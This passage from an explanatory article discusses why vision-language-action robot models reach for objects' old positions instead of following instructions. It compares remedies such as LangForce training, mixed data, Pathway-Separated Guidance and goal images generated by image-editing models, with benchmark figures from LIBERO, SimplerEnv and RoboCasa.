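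Masking can disrupt a network for reasons unrelated to the blocked information. Such disruption is unlikely to explain the effect of the direct cut, because the success rate in familiar scenes was high and the cut improved performance. But Zhang and colleagues masked only π0.5 and π0, with one simulated arm. In π0, neither cut produced more than a couple of clear reaches, which fits that model's weaker attention to moved objects. Two models can make the same mistake for different reasons, so a remedy that works for one may fail for the other.

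### Training that makes the words count

The simplest remedy is better data. Lian and colleagues recommend recording more scenes in which several tasks are possible, so that only the instruction can settle which one to do. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest moving the objects between recordings as well. But collecting robot data is expensive, so Lian and colleagues also propose a way to get more from existing recordings. Their method, LangForce, is based on the score

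log p(ℓ | v, a) − log p(ℓ | v)

which measures how much easier it becomes to guess the instruction from the image once the action is known. Suppose "put the bowl in the drawer" and "put the bowl on the stove" are equally common in a scene. If the model moves towards the drawer for one and the stove for the other, its movement identifies the instruction and earns one bit. If it moves the same way for both, it earns nothing.

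LangForce adds 64 tokens to a vision-language model to collect information for the action expert, which reads nothing else from the model. The model processes its input in order, so each token can use only what comes before it. Training uses two arrangements. In one, the added tokens come between the image and the instruction, so they can use only the image. In the other, they come after both. LangForce trains the model to predict movements in both arrangements and adds the score as an extra reward. When the robot acts, it uses only the second arrangement.

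On SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the training recordings, LangForce raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5%. Adding only the 64 tokens raised it to 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the new training. On RoboCasa, success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. A physical arm picking up one of four vegetables succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, up from 71. With a single block of an unfamiliar colour, it succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, up from 2.

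These improvements are useful, but they may not come from closer attention to the instruction. The results count completed tasks and don't separate wrong choices from dropped objects. The score LangForce computes also differs from the one it derives, because it uses the added tokens that receive information only from the image. These tokens can't contain anything about the instruction that the image doesn't. The training may help for some other reason, such as making the tokens a better summary of the scene. Moving the objects or changing the requests, as Zhang and colleagues did, would be a more direct test.

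Mixing ordinary image-and-text data into the robot training is another option. The BeTTER paper tested this on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark that gives robots sequences of five tasks in an unfamiliar environment. The average number completed in a row rose from 3.86 with robot data alone to 4.09 with the mixture. On LIBERO, even a model without either kind of preparation succeeded 97.4% of the time, so a high score there is weak evidence that a model understands language well.

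### Correcting the movement as it forms

Zhang and colleagues also turned their masks into a remedy that requires no training, called Pathway-Separated Guidance. At each of the ten refinement steps, the model predicts a velocity v, which is the direction in which to change the planned movements. The program computes v again with each route masked. Subtracting these results from v gives the contribution of the grounding route, v_g, and of the direct route, v_d. The corrected velocity is

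v + a · v_g − b · v_d

with a = 5 and b = 1. For the grounding route, the program masks only the connections between the names of objects and the main camera's image.

Suppose that a positive velocity moves the arm towards the moved soup and a negative one moves it towards the soup's old place. The model predicts −2. With the grounding route masked it predicts −3, so v_g is −2 − (−3) = +1. With the direct route masked it predicts 0, so v_d is −2 − 0 = −2. The corrected velocity is −2 + 5 + 2 = +5, so the arm heads for the soup.

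The next table compares this method with two others, CAG and RSS, on all ten LIBERO Object tasks with moved items. CAG strengthens the effect of the whole instruction without retraining. RSS is a version of π0.5 that its developers retrained to depend more on language. Figures are in per cent.

| Method | Closed on the moved item | Completed the task | Success on the original LIBERO tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
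| π0.5 | 22.0 | 16.6 | 96.7 |
| π0.5 with CAG | 26.6 | 16.4 | 87.7 |
| π0.5 with Pathway-Separated Guidance | 52.6 | 40.8 | 95.2 |
| RSS | 78.8 | 54.8 | 96.6 |

Strengthening the whole instruction barely helped, because it strengthens the shortcut as well as the grounding. When the target was the alphabet soup, CAG reduced correct reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50, and the gripper usually closed on the butter instead. Retraining worked best in this test, but on LIBERO Goal with moved objects, RSS reached the target less often than unmodified π0.5.

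Zhang and colleagues chose a and b using some of the tests' starting positions. Correct reaches still rose from 18.2% to 42.5% on trials that shared neither a task nor a starting position with that selection. But the method can only amplify what the model has encoded. With π0, it produced 6 reaches in 500 trials and no completed tasks.

Guidance also helped only partly when objects in LIBERO Goal scenes were more than 30 cm from their training positions, raising correct reaches from 24% to 50%. Replacing the model's own grounding signal with a push in the object's true direction raised them to 81%, so the arm could evidently make many of the movements that the uncorrected model never attempted.

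### Tying words to pictures of the outcome

Training can also link words more closely to the states they describe. In *Temporal Representation Alignment* (2025), Myers, Zheng and colleagues train a model to give similar encodings to an instruction, the current state and later states from the same demonstration. The same policy can then pursue a goal given as a sentence or an image. The researchers report better performance with both kinds of goal on tasks that combine several learned steps.

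This approach may help when objects are moved. The final scene, with the soup in the basket, looks much the same wherever the soup started, so an encoding based on later states could depend less on the old starting position. But the policy still learns its movements by imitation. If the soup always started in the same place during training, the policy could learn to reach for that place whenever it receives the new encoding.

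A robot can also turn the instruction into a picture before it moves. Black, Nakamoto and colleagues (2023) do this in *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models*. Their system works in a loop:

1. An image-editing model receives the current camera view and the instruction.
2. It draws what the scene should look like a little later, for instance with the gripper around the soup.
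3. A goal-conditioned policy moves the arm towards that picture.
4. After a short time, the system draws a new picture from the new view.

Because each picture is an edited version of the current view, it can keep the present lighting, unlike a photograph taken earlier. A person can also inspect the picture and, if it shows the gripper around the butter, stop the robot before it touches anything. Few people would want to approve a new picture every few seconds, so inspection is more realistic for occasional or risky steps.

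The policy can still make the wrong movement when given a correct picture, because it can have shortcuts of its own. The image-editing model may also learn to draw the gripper wherever it usually went in the training videos. VideoVLA, a 2025 system that Lian and colleagues include in their comparison, generates the movements and the expected future images together. A person could check the images against the request, but one model produces both the images and the movements, so the same error could affect both. VideoVLA scored 53.1% on SimplerEnv, slightly below the model that LangForce improved.

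Pictures are most useful for checking which object the robot is about to handle and where it will put the object. For requests that depend on the order of events or on avoiding something throughout the task, a person would have to inspect something else, such as a program or a list of conditions.
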